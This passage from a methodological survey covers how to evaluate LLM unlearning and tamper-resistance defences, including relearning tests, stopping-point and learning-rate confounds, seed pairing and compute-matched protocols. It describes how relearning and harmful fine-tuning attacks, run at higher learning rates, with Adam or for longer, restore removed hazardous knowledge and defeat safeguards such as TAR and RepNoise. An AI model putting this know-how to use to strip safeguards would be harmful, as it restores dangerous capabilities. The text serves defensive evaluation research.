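Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model, such as facts about private people or material useful for cyberattacks. Researchers usually check the result with a *relearning test*, which trains the unlearned model again and measures how much of the knowledge returns. They check tamper resistance in much the same way. An unlearning run can stop too early and remove less knowledge than the runs it is compared with. If the relearning test stops too early, a weak safeguard looks stronger than it is.

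The evidence is about stopping points, learning rates and the length of tests, and doesn't isolate the effect of annealing. Most of these cases are therefore related to the confound in optimizer comparisons, but aren't examples of it.

### One method at two strengths

Most unlearning methods use a forget set of material to remove and a retain set of material to keep. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) does the same but eases off once the model gives the text a much lower probability than the original model did. RMU pushes the model's internal activations on forget text towards a random direction. A developer has to decide when to stop, because applying any of these methods more strongly tends to damage other abilities.

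That decision can matter more than the choice of method. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied gradient ascent to Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on questions about cyberattacks fell from 57.6 to 25.1 per cent, about chance for four options, and the MMLU score fell from 65.1 to 61.3. After the relearning test, accuracy on the cyberattack questions returned to 57.0 per cent.

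*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) also used gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, and its model recovered at most 1.2 points. But unlearning had wrecked the model, raising its perplexity on ordinary encyclopedia text about a thousandfold. The two studies also used different relearning tests and training set-ups, so they differ in more than the strength of the unlearning. Their results don't show whether gradient ascent resists relearning.

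The strength of unlearning is a confounder here, as schedule state is in pretraining. It differs between the arms and changes the measured outcome, but it isn't what is being studied. Decaying the learning rate in both arms wouldn't make the strengths equal.

### Comparing methods at equal forgetting

Xiao and colleagues propose a method called minor component unlearning (MCU), which depends on where unlearning changes a model. Activations on forget text vary mostly along a few directions, and ordinary unlearning acts mainly along those. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction $k$ after $T$ steps is

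$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that direction and $c$ is a constant that includes the learning rate. Changes along high-variance directions therefore reverse fastest. MCU removes those directions before it computes the unlearning loss, which moves the changes to directions that recover slowly.

For the relearning test, they retrained each model on most of the removed facts and questioned it about the rest. In their main comparison on cyberattack questions, the baseline's accuracy rose 17.0 points, from 20.2 to 37.2 per cent, and the MCU model's rose 5.7 points, from 25.9 to 31.6 per cent. About half of the difference between these increases arises only because the MCU model had forgotten less and so started higher.

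Xiao and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every epoch of unlearning, ran the relearning test on each one, and compared checkpoints that had forgotten the same amount.

| Questions | Method | Unlearning steps | Accuracy before relearning | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Baseline | 96 | 23.6 | 38.9 |
| Cyberattacks | Baseline with MCU | 208 | 23.9 | 32.6 |
| Biology | Baseline | 154 | 23.2 | 29.6 |
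| Biology | Baseline with MCU | 231 | 22.8 | 25.4 |

MCU keeps its advantage after the matching, and the loss on general text was almost the same in both arms. A comparison at equal steps would have been misleading because MCU needed 1.5 to 2.2 times as many steps as the baseline to forget as much. Its model would have been only partly unlearned when the baseline had finished unlearning.

The extra steps also remain a difference between the arms. A baseline that reached the same accuracy more slowly, at a lower learning rate, would show whether a longer unlearning run by itself makes forgetting more durable. The size of the advantage is also uncertain. There are only about 40 held-out questions on cyberattacks and 30 on biology, so the differences of 6.3 and 4.2 points amount to one to three questions. However, the measure averages the probability of the correct answer, which makes it somewhat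 less noisy than counting right answers.

MCU is also not clearly better than every alternative. On the cyberattack questions, adding sharpness-aware minimization to the same baseline left accuracy after relearning at 28.5 per cent, which is lower, and therefore better, than the 31.6 per cent with MCU. Both models had forgotten roughly the same amount before relearning. On biology, MCU did better, with 26.4 per cent against 31.4 per cent for sharpness-aware minimization.

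Researchers can instead match unlearning methods on retained ability. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) tried many settings for each method and reported the setting that produced the most forgetting while keeping at least 99 per cent of the original MMLU score. They tested only questions that the original model answered correctly whatever the order of the options, so every method started from 100 per cent. Their own method, which suppresses selected internal features when a question resembles the forget set, reduced accuracy on hazardous biology to 29.6 per cent, compared with 50.0 per cent for RMU and 99.4 per cent for gradient ascent.

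So gradient ascent forgets almost nothing if the rule forbids damage, but forgets down to chance if the rule requires forgetting. A relearning test on the nearly unchanged model would be pointless. Reporting accuracy after relearning at several levels of forgetting, along with the damage at each level, avoids depending on one rule. The learning–forgetting frontier used earlier for fine-tuning works the same way.

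### When resistance means that the model has collapsed

Ataee and Triantafillou designed TRIAGE to show what kind of change an unlearning run has made. For a set of $n$ texts $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, it measures how sensitive the loss $L$ is to each parameter $\theta_i$:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\partial L(x_j)/\partial\theta_i\big)^2$$

If $s$ lists these values for the original model and $s'$ lists them for the unlearned one, the size of the change is

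$$\frac{\lVert s' - s\rVert}{\lVert s\rVert}$$

TRIAGE computes this change for the forget text, for related text that the model should keep, and for general text. If all three changes are below 1.5 per cent, it classes the run as having done nothing. If the change for general text is above 1 per cent and is at least three quarters of the larger of the other two changes, it classes the run as destructive. It divides the remaining runs by whether the forget text or the related text changed more.

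They then ran one relearning test on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B.

| State after unlearning | Methods | Accuracy recovered, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Practically unchanged | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Changed but still working on general text | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Collapsed | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 0.0 to 1.2 |

Ranking by recovery alone would put the collapsed models at the top, along with models that never forgot anything and so had nothing to recover. Every method that removed knowledge from a working model would rank below them.

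A general benchmark would have identified the collapsed models just as well, since their general accuracy also fell severely. TRIAGE's new contribution is the comparison with related text, but the evidence for it is less clear. DPO, a preference-training method, changed the model's sensitivity to related text by 17.8 per cent and to the forget text by 7.6 per cent, but accuracy on related questions fell by only 6.6 per cent. Across 12 methods, the internal measure of selectivity was essentially uncorrelated with the accuracy measure. The internal measure may be detecting damage that the questions do not detect, or harmless changes.

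The classes also describe individual unlearned models, not methods. RMU barely changed one base model, changed two others mainly on the forget text, and changed a fourth at least as much on related text as on the forget text. Ataee and Triantafillou ran the relearning test on only one of these base models.

### When resistance means that the model cannot learn

A model can still work well and resist relearning only because it has become hard to train at all. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, show how a defence can cause this by accident. Some defences simulate relearning during training and teach the model to keep the removed answers suppressed afterwards. Let $\theta_0$ be the unlearned model, $\theta_\phi$ the defended one and $\Delta$ the weight change from a simulated relearning run. The defence minimizes

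$$\mathcal{L}_F(\theta_\phi+\Delta) + w\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,p_{\theta_\phi+\Delta}\big)$$

The first term penalizes the return of removed answers. The second, with weight $w$, keeps the predictions on retain text close to those of a reference model.

If the reference is $\theta_0$, the second term penalizes everything that $\Delta$ changed on the retain text, including ordinary learning. Li and colleagues' update-matched unlearning (UMU) uses $\theta_0+\Delta$ as the reference instead. Changes that the update makes in both models then cancel, so only the changes the defence added count as damage. Giving two arms the same schedule state follows the same reasoning, but UMU applies it in a training objective rather than in a comparison of arms.

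The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictional authors. Relearning is the overlap with the removed answers after the model was retrained on a small part of the forget set. The new task is sorting news stories by topic. The final checkpoint was chosen by the same rule for both defended models.

| Defence added to the unlearned model | Relearning (lower is better) | Accuracy on the new task |
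|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 82.0 |
| Reference from before the update | 23.9 | 78.9 |
| Update-matched reference | 25.0 | 85.2 |

The relearning scores slightly favour the older kind of reference, but the model that used it learned the new task worse than the undefended model did. With the weight $w$ tripled, the relearning score fell to 9.7 with the older reference and 11.3 with the matched one, while accuracy on the new task was 74.4 and 84.6 respectively. Part of the older version's apparent resistance to relearning therefore seems to be resistance to training in general. A relearning test needs a control in which every model also learns a harmless task, under comparable training settings.

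UMU's results are less impressive than they first appear, for two reasons. First, Li and colleagues chose the final checkpoint using short trials on news sorting, the task in the table. On sentiment, paraphrase and mathematics tasks, which they did not use for selection, UMU improved on the undefended model by only about one point. Second, according to the abstract, UMU reduced relearning by an average of 30.4 points "across all four base unlearning methods", but the detailed results match that figure only if NPO is excluded. For NPO, the reduction was about 3 points, because the NPO models had recovered very little to begin with.

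### Recovery curves and random seeds

Two models that start a relearning test at different levels have different amounts of room to recover. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, allow for this by rescaling each curve. If $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the removed answers at measurement $t$, $p_0$ its value after unlearning and $p_{\text{orig}}$ its value before unlearning, then

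$$y_t = \frac{p_t - p_0}{p_{\text{orig}} - p_0}$$

is 0 when nothing has returned and 1 when the model is back where it started. The average height of the curve summarizes the whole test in one number. Unlearning with SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO, had closed 53 per cent of the gap halfway through the test.

Their method, CLReg, pushes the model's internal representations of forget text away from those of retain text. They repeated the comparison with three random seeds:

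| Seed | SimNPO | SimNPO with CLReg | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.310 | 0.241 | −0.069 |
| 1 | 0.352 | 0.218 | −0.134 |
| 2 | 0.324 | 0.224 | −0.100 |

CLReg slowed recovery every time, but a study with one seed could have reported an effect of 0.07 or one almost twice as large. The three differences give a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.18. For plain gradient difference, a variant of gradient ascent that also trains on the retain set, CLReg reduced the score from 0.383 to 0.130, but this was measured with only one seed.

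The average also hides the shape of the curve. Tang and Khanna took a measurement each time the number of training steps doubled and gave every interval equal weight, so the first eighth of the test accounts for more than half of the score. A method that delays recovery briefly and then fails completely can still score fairly well, so researchers should report the final value alongside the average. Rescaling is also unreliable when a model has forgotten very little, because the denominator is close to zero and small fluctuations look like large recoveries.

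Another of their experiments shows the value of matching compute. They first separated the representations for five epochs without any forgetting, then applied ordinary unlearning for ten. This raised SimNPO's overall score to 0.771, from 0.688 with ten epochs of unlearning alone. But fifteen epochs of unlearning alone reached 0.734, so more than half of the apparent gain came from longer training. Longer training barely helped NPO, which scored 0.648 after ten epochs of unlearning alone, 0.654 after fifteen and 0.704 with the separation stage. In effect, the ten-epoch SimNPO baseline was undertrained because it was too short, not because of its learning rate.

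NPO shows how much the result depends on the test. On TOFU, Tang and Khanna found that NPO models hardly relearned the facts, with an average curve height of 0.07, and Li and colleagues also saw no recovery. On cyberattack questions, Xiao and colleagues saw accuracy after NPO return from 23.9 to 57.1 per cent, almost the original 57.6. The TOFU models had learned their facts in a short fine-tuning run, and the others during pretraining. This might explain the difference, although NPO models also recovered little in Li and colleagues' tests on facts about real people, where NPO had damaged much of the knowledge it should have kept. The tests also differ in how hard they try to restore the knowledge and in whether the model must write an answer or choose one.

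### Learning rate, optimizer and length of the relearning test

The learning rate of a relearning test partly determines how long the test really is. Suppose unlearning has moved the parameters by $e_0$ along a direction with curvature $\gamma$, and relearning uses plain gradient descent at rate $\eta$. In the simple quadratic model that Xiao and colleagues use, the displacement left after $T$ steps is

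$$e_T = (1-\eta\gamma)^T e_0 \approx e^{-\eta\gamma T}\,e_0$$

Recovery depends on $\eta T$, the learning rate summed over all steps. If $\eta\gamma T = 2$, relearning reverses 86 per cent of the displacement. At a tenth of the learning rate and the same number of steps, it reverses 18 per cent.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested existing unlearning methods and safeguards on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at several learning rates. The table gives accuracy on hazardous biology for five of them. TAR trains a model against simulated tampering, and RepNoise disrupts the model's internal representations of harmful text.

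| Method | Before the test | After, at the lowest rate | After, at ten times that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 29.0 | 30.7 | 63.8 |
| Gradient difference | 22.7 | 44.4 | 61.6 |
| RepNoise | 32.5 | 46.8 | 62.7 |
| NPO | 28.2 | 50.6 | 61.6 |
| RMU | 25.9 | 55.8 | 63.4 |

The methods look very different at the lowest rate, where TAR seems to prevent recovery almost completely, but they all end within about two points of each other at ten times that rate. Several of these methods therefore delay relearning only at low rates, and a ranking from the lowest rate alone is weak evidence of how well they would resist someone who can choose the rate.

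Part of TAR's resistance at the low learning rate may come from ending the test too early, since most of the low-rate runs seem to have stopped at a fixed step limit. If both tests used the same schedule shape, TAR's low-rate run had received only about three quarters of the summed learning rate that was enough for recovery at the higher rate. The formula above would predict substantial recovery by that point, so TAR apparently also delays the start of relearning. RepNoise's low-rate run had received about 1.7 times the summed learning rate that was enough at the higher rate, yet it had recovered only half as much as the higher-rate run, so the low rate itself seems to matter for RepNoise.

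Rosati and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect such dependence. They treat resistance to fine-tuning as control over how fast training converges. Where the loss is sharply curved, gradient descent is stable only with small steps, so raising the curvature slows it down. Their defence, SpecDef, enlarges selected components of the weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's outputs. They also prove that a sufficiently knowledgeable attacker can undo a broad class of these defences, including their own, using resources that grow only linearly with model size. Such defences can help prevent accidental loss of safeguards but are much weaker against a determined adversary.

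Adam rescales its steps, so a defence that works by making gradients small should slow plain gradient descent much more than Adam. Resistance measured with plain gradient descent could therefore weaken under Adam. Researchers should name the optimizer when they claim resistance, just as they should when they claim a pretraining speedup.

Resistance can also weaken as the test continues. Tang and Khanna conclude that CLReg slows relearning but does not prevent it. The data-filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* are stronger evidence of durability, partly because their test was much longer than most.

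A common remedy is to report the worst result over several learning rates and test lengths. Li and colleagues do this for both targeted relearning and ordinary fine-tuning on harmless instructions, and Xiao and colleagues report the highest point of a smoothed recovery curve. Taking a maximum also picks up chance fluctuations, so it should be taken over the same number of measurements in every arm.

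The original confound could occur most directly in relearning tests. A test that ends at a high learning rate may leave noise in the weights that hides recovered knowledge, and the amount of noise could differ between defences. A short cooldown at the end of the test in each arm would reveal the hidden knowledge. The learning-rate results above don't show whether this happens, because they compare whole runs at different rates rather than the same run before and after decay.

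### Robust overfitting in image classifiers

The history of adversarial training provides a warning against always measuring at the annealed endpoint. An adversarial attack on an image classifier changes an image very slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Adversarial training looks for such a change $\delta$ at every step and trains the classifier on the altered image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

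The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the change small. The *robust error* is the share of test images that an attack within this limit causes the classifier to get wrong.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, trained classifiers with a learning rate that fell in steps. Robust error on test images fell sharply just after the first drop in learning rate. It then rose for most of the remaining training, even as robust error on the training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on four image datasets, including ImageNet, and also with smoother learning rate schedules.

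Simply stopping ordinary adversarial training near its best point, instead of running it to the end, matched the gains of virtually all the recent improvements on the basic method. Suppose, for illustration, that the basic method has a robust error of 48 per cent at its best checkpoint and 54 per cent at the end, and a new method has 47 per cent at its best checkpoint. Comparing the new method's best checkpoint with the basic method's last one gives an improvement of seven points, of which only one is real.

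Later work has reduced robust overfitting and partly explained it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting May Be Mitigated by Properly Learned Smoothening*, reduced it by averaging weights during training and training partly on another model's softened predictions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, describe adversarial training as a contest between the classifier and the attack. In their account, the drop in learning rate makes the classifier better at memorizing its training images, and the attack is no longer strong enough to prevent this. Strengthening the attack or restraining the classifier after the drop largely prevented the overfitting, even in very long runs.

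Robust overfitting resembles the optimizer confound in that the measured difference depends on where each arm is in its learning-rate schedule, so mismatched stopping points can produce a spurious gain. A language model checkpoint from before the decay has a worse loss than the finished model, but a classifier checkpoint from just after the first learning-rate drop can have lower robust error than the finished classifier. In that case, moving both arms to the end of the schedule would compare two overfitted classifiers. Removing noise would not fix this, because the classifier has learned something harmful since the first drop.

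A fair comparison in this setting uses the same rule and the same number of candidates to select a checkpoint from each arm by its robust error on held-out images, then measures the selected checkpoints on separate test images. Any safety property that gets worse during annealing could need the same procedure. For example, if a language model's refusals peaked halfway through a cooldown, its developers would have to weigh the refusals lost by finishing the cooldown against the general ability gained. They would not see this tradeoff if they compared only the annealed endpoints.

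## A comparison protocol and its cost

The following seven-step protocol compares a training intervention with a baseline. It is based mainly on the optimizer experiments, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. State the claim and the stage at which people will use the model. A claim about chat models needs measurements after fine-tuning, while a claim about pretraining loss does not.
2. Fix the budget and its unit, and plan every learning-rate schedule in that unit. Otherwise one arm can finish annealing while the other is still partway through.
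3. Tune both arms by the same search rules, because the better-tuned arm can win without the better method.
4. Anneal each arm at several budgets and at least two model sizes. A lead at one budget or size may shrink or reverse at another.
5. Repeat the comparison with paired random seeds to find out whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.
6. Report the gap before and after annealing. The change between the two tells other researchers whether they can skip annealing when they screen similar interventions.
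7. If developers will fine-tune the model, fine-tune both arms and measure again, with a learning rate tuned for each arm. The better base model doesn't always give the better fine-tuned one.

### What counts towards the budget

Many interventions need extra computation, and the compute budget should include it. *Pre-pretraining*, for example, trains a model briefly on artificial sequences before it sees ordinary text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) fixes the total compute $C$ in most of its experiments, so an arm that spends a share $\alpha$ on artificial sequences has only $(1-\alpha)C$ left for ordinary text. This tests whether the artificial data helps more than the text it replaces, not just whether adding it helps. Similarly, the budget for a data filter's arm should include the compute used by the classifier that scores the documents.

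Repeating a small dataset raises a related problem, because more repetitions usually mean a longer run. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) varies how often a model sees 100 million tokens of mathematics and code, with a separate training length and schedule for each repetition count. It also includes a control that fixes the total tokens and the cosine horizon at 4 billion and changes only the share of repeated text. Developers who repeat a small set of safety documents would need the same control.

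The longest budget should be long enough for an early advantage to fade. According to *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), earlier studies of pre-pretraining typically stopped ordinary training after about 2 billion tokens, when any gain might still be temporary. Its own experiments used 21 billion tokens, and 100 billion for a 3-billion-parameter model.

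### How much tuning is enough

Small models take less compute per tuning trial but need more trials. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 to 268 million parameters at randomly chosen settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. A researcher would therefore need about 36 random trials at 4 million parameters, and about 9 at 134 million, for a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one result that close.

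That standard is too loose for most comparisons. With four or five characters per token, 0.1 bits per character is a difference of roughly 0.3 in loss per token, about ten times the gap between many competing methods. A close comparison needs a finer search around the best settings from the first round. Giving both methods the same number of trials can also be unfair if one has more settings to tune. Wen and colleagues avoided this by tuning each method until changing any single setting no longer helped.

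Lourie and colleagues recommend doing most of the tuning on small models. If the amount of data grows in proportion to model size, one run with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million. They also recommend using a few widely separated model sizes instead of many similar ones, and they used two sizes to fit a scaling law and a third to check it. Laws fitted to separate samples of runs gave widely different predictions for models far larger than those they had trained, so the law can't replace a comparison at the larger size.

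The same study also supports annealing the small runs. Lowering the learning rate cut the squared error of the scaling law's predictions by 98 per cent, and tuning separately for each budget cut it by 50 per cent.

### Several endpoints from one run

Cooldown branches reduce the compute needed to anneal at several budgets. Suppose researchers want endpoints at 20, 40 and 80 billion tokens, with a cooldown over the last 20 per cent of each budget. They train each arm at a constant learning rate, in a run called the *trunk*, and save checkpoints at 16, 32 and 64 billion tokens. They then start cooldowns of 4, 8 and 16 billion tokens from these checkpoints.

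Each checkpoint must include the optimizer's running averages as well as the weights. If a branch started with empty averages, its first steps would depend on only a few gradients, and the resulting disruption could differ between optimizers. Starting with empty averages is acceptable when every arm does so and uses the same optimizer.

The checkpoint should also record the position in the training data. The branch can then continue from there, so that the endpoint at 20 billion tokens has been trained on exactly the first 20 billion. The trunk later trains on the branch's text at the full learning rate. Both arms should train on their text in the same order, and a filtered arm should skip the removed documents without reshuffling the rest.

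Data order can bias a comparison even when it is the same for both methods. Wen and colleagues found that the software used to test the optimizer Sophia did not fully shuffle the text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than with proper shuffling.

If $D_i$ are the token counts of the endpoints, $D_{\max}$ the largest of them and $c$ the fraction of each run spent on the cooldown, one arm costs

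$$(1-c)\,D_{\max} + c\sum_i D_i$$

In the example this is $64 + 28 = 92$ billion tokens, whereas separate runs would require $20 + 40 + 80 = 140$ billion. The two shorter endpoints add only 12 billion to the 80 billion that a single run to the longest endpoint would take. Shortening the cooldowns to 10 per cent would lower the total only to 86 billion, which is too small a saving to justify risking incomplete annealing.

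The saving grows with the number of endpoints. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, Hägele and colleagues estimated how much compute the Chinchilla study would have needed with this method. They assumed four training lengths per model and cooldowns of 10 per cent, and found that the total would have fallen from $5.59 \times 10^{23}$ to $2.36 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or 42 per cent of the original.

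In their OpenEuroLLM runs, Ajroldi and colleagues used intermediate endpoints at eight lengths from 6 to 200 billion tokens and continued the longest runs to 300 billion. They estimate that this took about half as much compute as separate cosine runs. The formula gives a similar ratio, with 404 billion tokens instead of 818 billion for a configuration with all nine endpoints.

They also report that the decay runs took about 78.6 per cent of their compute, which doesn't fit the stated design. The formula gives a share of about 40 per cent, and with nine endpoints and 20 per cent cooldowns the share could not exceed 69 per cent. The higher figure must come from a different way of counting. Even at 40 per cent, cooldowns take up a large part of the compute in a sweep with many endpoints.

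A trunk has only one peak learning rate, which may not suit all its endpoints. Researchers therefore need a trunk for each candidate rate, although each trunk still covers every training budget. They also can't copy the peak from a cosine recipe, because Hägele and colleagues found that the best constant rate was about half the best cosine peak. The three endpoints from one trunk are no substitute for runs with different seeds, because a loss spike at 10 billion tokens, for example, could affect all of them.

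If the intervention starts late, both arms can share the trunk. A comparison that adds safety documents only in the last 20 per cent of an 80-billion-token run would use $64 + 2 \times 16 = 96$ billion training tokens across both arms, instead of 160 billion.

Reporting the gap before annealing requires no extra training at 20 and 40 billion tokens, because the trunk passes through both points. At 80 billion, each trunk would have to continue for another 16 billion tokens at the constant learning rate.

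### Paired seeds

A random seed determines the model's initial weights and often the order of its data. In a paired comparison, researchers train both methods with the same seeds and analyse the difference between the two runs that share each seed. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), for instance, the paired runs share their initial weights and data order.

With $M$ pairs, standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and a correlation $\rho$ between the two arms' results, the variance of the average difference is

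$$\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{M}$$

*FlowCred* (2026), which proposes a training method for video generators, gives an equivalent formula. With separate seeds, the last term in the numerator is zero. If both standard deviations are 0.004 and the correlation is 0.75, pairing halves the random error in the average difference. Achieving the same reduction without pairing would take four times as many runs.

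Pairing seeds helps only when a seed that is good for one arm also tends to be good for the other. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) makes this point with an economic simulation. Two optimizers may follow such different paths that their results are hardly correlated, and pairing would then do no better than using separate seeds.

In the example, increasing the number of pairs from three to six narrows the 95 per cent confidence interval from about ±0.007 to about ±0.003. The study of repetition counts used six pairs at 520 million parameters to compare 4, 8 and 16 repetitions, then compared 8 and 16 again with six new seeds. New seeds are a good precaution after any selection, because the first-round winner may have won partly by chance.

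### The cost of a whole comparison

Suppose the larger model has 1 billion parameters, and the smaller model has a quarter of the parameters and trains on a quarter of the tokens. A trunk with its three branches then takes a sixteenth as much compute at the smaller size. One unit of compute in the table is the amount needed to train one large trunk and its branches, on 92 billion tokens in total.

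| Work, for both arms together | Trunks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, 16 settings per arm | 32 | 2.00 |
| Small model, six new pairs of seeds | 12 | 0.75 |
| Large model, three learning rates per arm | 6 | 6.00 |
| Large model, one new pair of seeds | 2 | 2.00 |
| Total | 52 | 10.75 |

Training each arm once to 80 billion tokens would take 1.74 units, so the full protocol takes about six times as much. It would take about 16.4 units with separate runs for every endpoint instead of branches, and fine-tuning adds little.

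The learning-rate sweep on the large model accounts for more than half of the total compute. Researchers could skip it if they trusted their rules for scaling the settings, but the dispute over Muon's speedup shows how such rules can go wrong. A safer way to save compute is to drop clearly worse candidates before annealing, where the intervention allows it.

### Schedules that need no horizon

A cheaper option is to average the weights and never run a cooldown. Meterez and colleagues tested this with a constant learning rate and with the schedule

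$$\eta_t = \eta\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{t+\alpha}}$$

in which $\alpha$ determines how soon the rate begins to fall. Neither schedule depends on the planned length. For their 150-million-parameter model they chose an $\alpha$ of 51,200 steps, so that the rate was still about a third of its peak at the end of the longest run, 32 times the Chinchilla amount. They evaluated a moving average of the weights whose half-life was always 4 per cent of the steps so far. The averaging window therefore grew with the run, while Hägele and colleagues had used fixed windows that did not fully match a cooldown.

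Meterez and colleagues chose the settings at 4× Chinchilla, continued the same runs, and compared them with cosine runs tuned for each length. At 150 million parameters, the averaged models trained with a constant learning rate had losses at most 0.0051 above the cosine runs, and those trained with the falling rate at most 0.0041 above. At 300 million parameters, both schedules gave lower losses than cosine at every length tested from 4× to 16×.

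In the earlier example of three endpoints, one averaged run would use 80 billion tokens instead of 92 billion. This saves only 13 per cent, so the main benefit is a usable endpoint at every checkpoint. On the earlier example curve, an error of 0.005 would correspond to a speedup of 3 to 5 per cent. The error would cancel between two arms only if averaging worked equally well for both.

The experiments covered only two small model sizes, trained with AdamW and no weight decay. Tuning at 4× Chinchilla is a rule of thumb. The short cosine baselines may also have been weak, because warmup took about 40 per cent of the run at 1× Chinchilla. For now, averaged checkpoints are useful for tracing how a gap develops, but researchers should confirm the gap with at least one cooldown branch per arm, especially when comparing optimizers.

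### Adapting the protocol to safety

To test a safety claim, researchers should measure the behaviour in question instead of the loss. Lourie and colleagues limit their small-scale method to changes in the model and its training, because models trained on different data can have equal loss but different abilities. A data filter's effect on loss is therefore a poor guide to its effect on hazardous knowledge. The smaller model must also be capable enough to show the behaviour. If a small model trained on unfiltered data scores at chance on questions about biological weapons, the comparison can't show that the filter works.

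Every arm should be annealed before the safety test, and intermediate checkpoints should be tested too if the behaviour might get worse during annealing. An arm that receives extra training on safety material needs a control with the same amount of extra training but no safety material. In *KletterMix*, Kraus, Härle and colleagues (2026) used this design to test German text. They trained five copies of a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint on about 12 billion more tokens, with fresh optimizer averages and the same annealing schedule. German text made up 0 to 20 per cent of the tokens, and English text made up the rest.

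The average score on four German benchmarks was 45.4 per cent for the model trained with no German text and 49.9 per cent for the model trained with 20 per cent German text. The 4.5-point gain can be credited to the German text because both models were annealed. Comparing the 20 per cent model with the original checkpoint would also have measured the effects of 12 billion more tokens and a falling learning rate. Each condition had only one run, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

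The length of the extra stage should also be tested. In *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025), researchers added medical or mathematical text in stages of 2.1 to 75 billion tokens. They annealed each stage so that annealing finished when the stage did, then compared the result with training without the added text. The same design with safety documents would show whether their effect grows, levels off or fades as the stage gets longer.

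Arms should also be equal in general ability or, for unlearning, in how much they have forgotten. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) tests an unlearning method that removes selected weights. It compares the method with others at equal retained ability, and with a similar pruning method that removes the same number of weights and changes the weights by almost the same amount overall. The method's resistance to relearning was better in each comparison, which makes it more likely that the choice of weights was responsible.

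Safety tests should continue into later training. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) notes that researchers usually compare an unlearned model with a retrained one immediately after unlearning. It proves that two models with matching predictions but different internal representations can make different predictions after a single update to the final layer.

Existing tamper tests are hard to compare. O'Brien and colleagues found that earlier fine-tuning attacks differed in models, data, batch size and length, and *TamperBench* (2026) calls the comparisons between many published defences inconclusive. It addresses this by searching for good attack settings separately for each model and attack. Few developers publish such tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model known to have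 reported results from pre-release adversarial fine-tuning.

A tamper test should cover several learning rates and the optimizer that an attacker would probably use. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes a method meant to slow relearning under plain gradient descent. When the researchers retrained an unlearned image generator with Adam, their method was about as vulnerable as the existing ones.

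The test should also run until the results level off. One workable rule is to keep doubling the number of steps until two doublings in a row change the result by less than a percentage point. A single flat stretch isn't enough, because some defences only delay the start of relearning. These tests take little compute compared with pretraining. Testing two arms at four learning rates, with three seeds for each rate, takes 24 runs. At 100 million tokens each, they would add 1.3 per cent to the 184 billion tokens of a single pair of trunks with branches.

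### Checking a published result

Suppose a developer reports that training on safety documents protects a 1-billion-parameter model against harmful fine-tuning. The baseline is a checkpoint taken after 80 billion tokens, before any fall in the learning rate. The other model is trained from that checkpoint for 8 billion more tokens, including some safety documents, while the learning rate falls to zero. Both models then receive the same instruction tuning and 200 steps of harmful fine-tuning. The baseline complies with 60 per cent of harmful requests and the other model with 35 per cent, a difference of 25 points. All the numbers are invented, including those from the repeated experiment in the last column.

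| Question | Published comparison | Repeated experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Does the measurement match the stage of use? | Yes, both are chat models | No change needed |
| Did every arm get the same budget and reach an annealed endpoint? | No, the baseline did neither | Baseline annealed over 8 billion more tokens |
| Did the control get the same extra training without the safety content? | No | 47% against 35%, a difference of 12 points |
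| Did the researchers tune each arm? | No, both shared one instruction-tuning rate | 46% against 36%, a difference of 10 points |
| Do the arms have equal general ability? | Not reported | 54.1 and 53.8 on general benchmarks |
| Did the test cover several learning rates and continue until results levelled off? | No, one rate and 200 steps | 76% against 70% in the strongest test, a difference of 6 points |
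| Is the difference larger than chance? | Unknown, one seed | Differences of 9, 2 and 7 points with three paired seeds |

About half of the original 25 points came from comparing an annealed model with an unannealed one that had also trained for less time. In a real case, the published comparison could instead have understated the benefit. Annealing can make a model easier to damage by fine-tuning, so the annealed control might have complied with more than 60 per cent of the requests.

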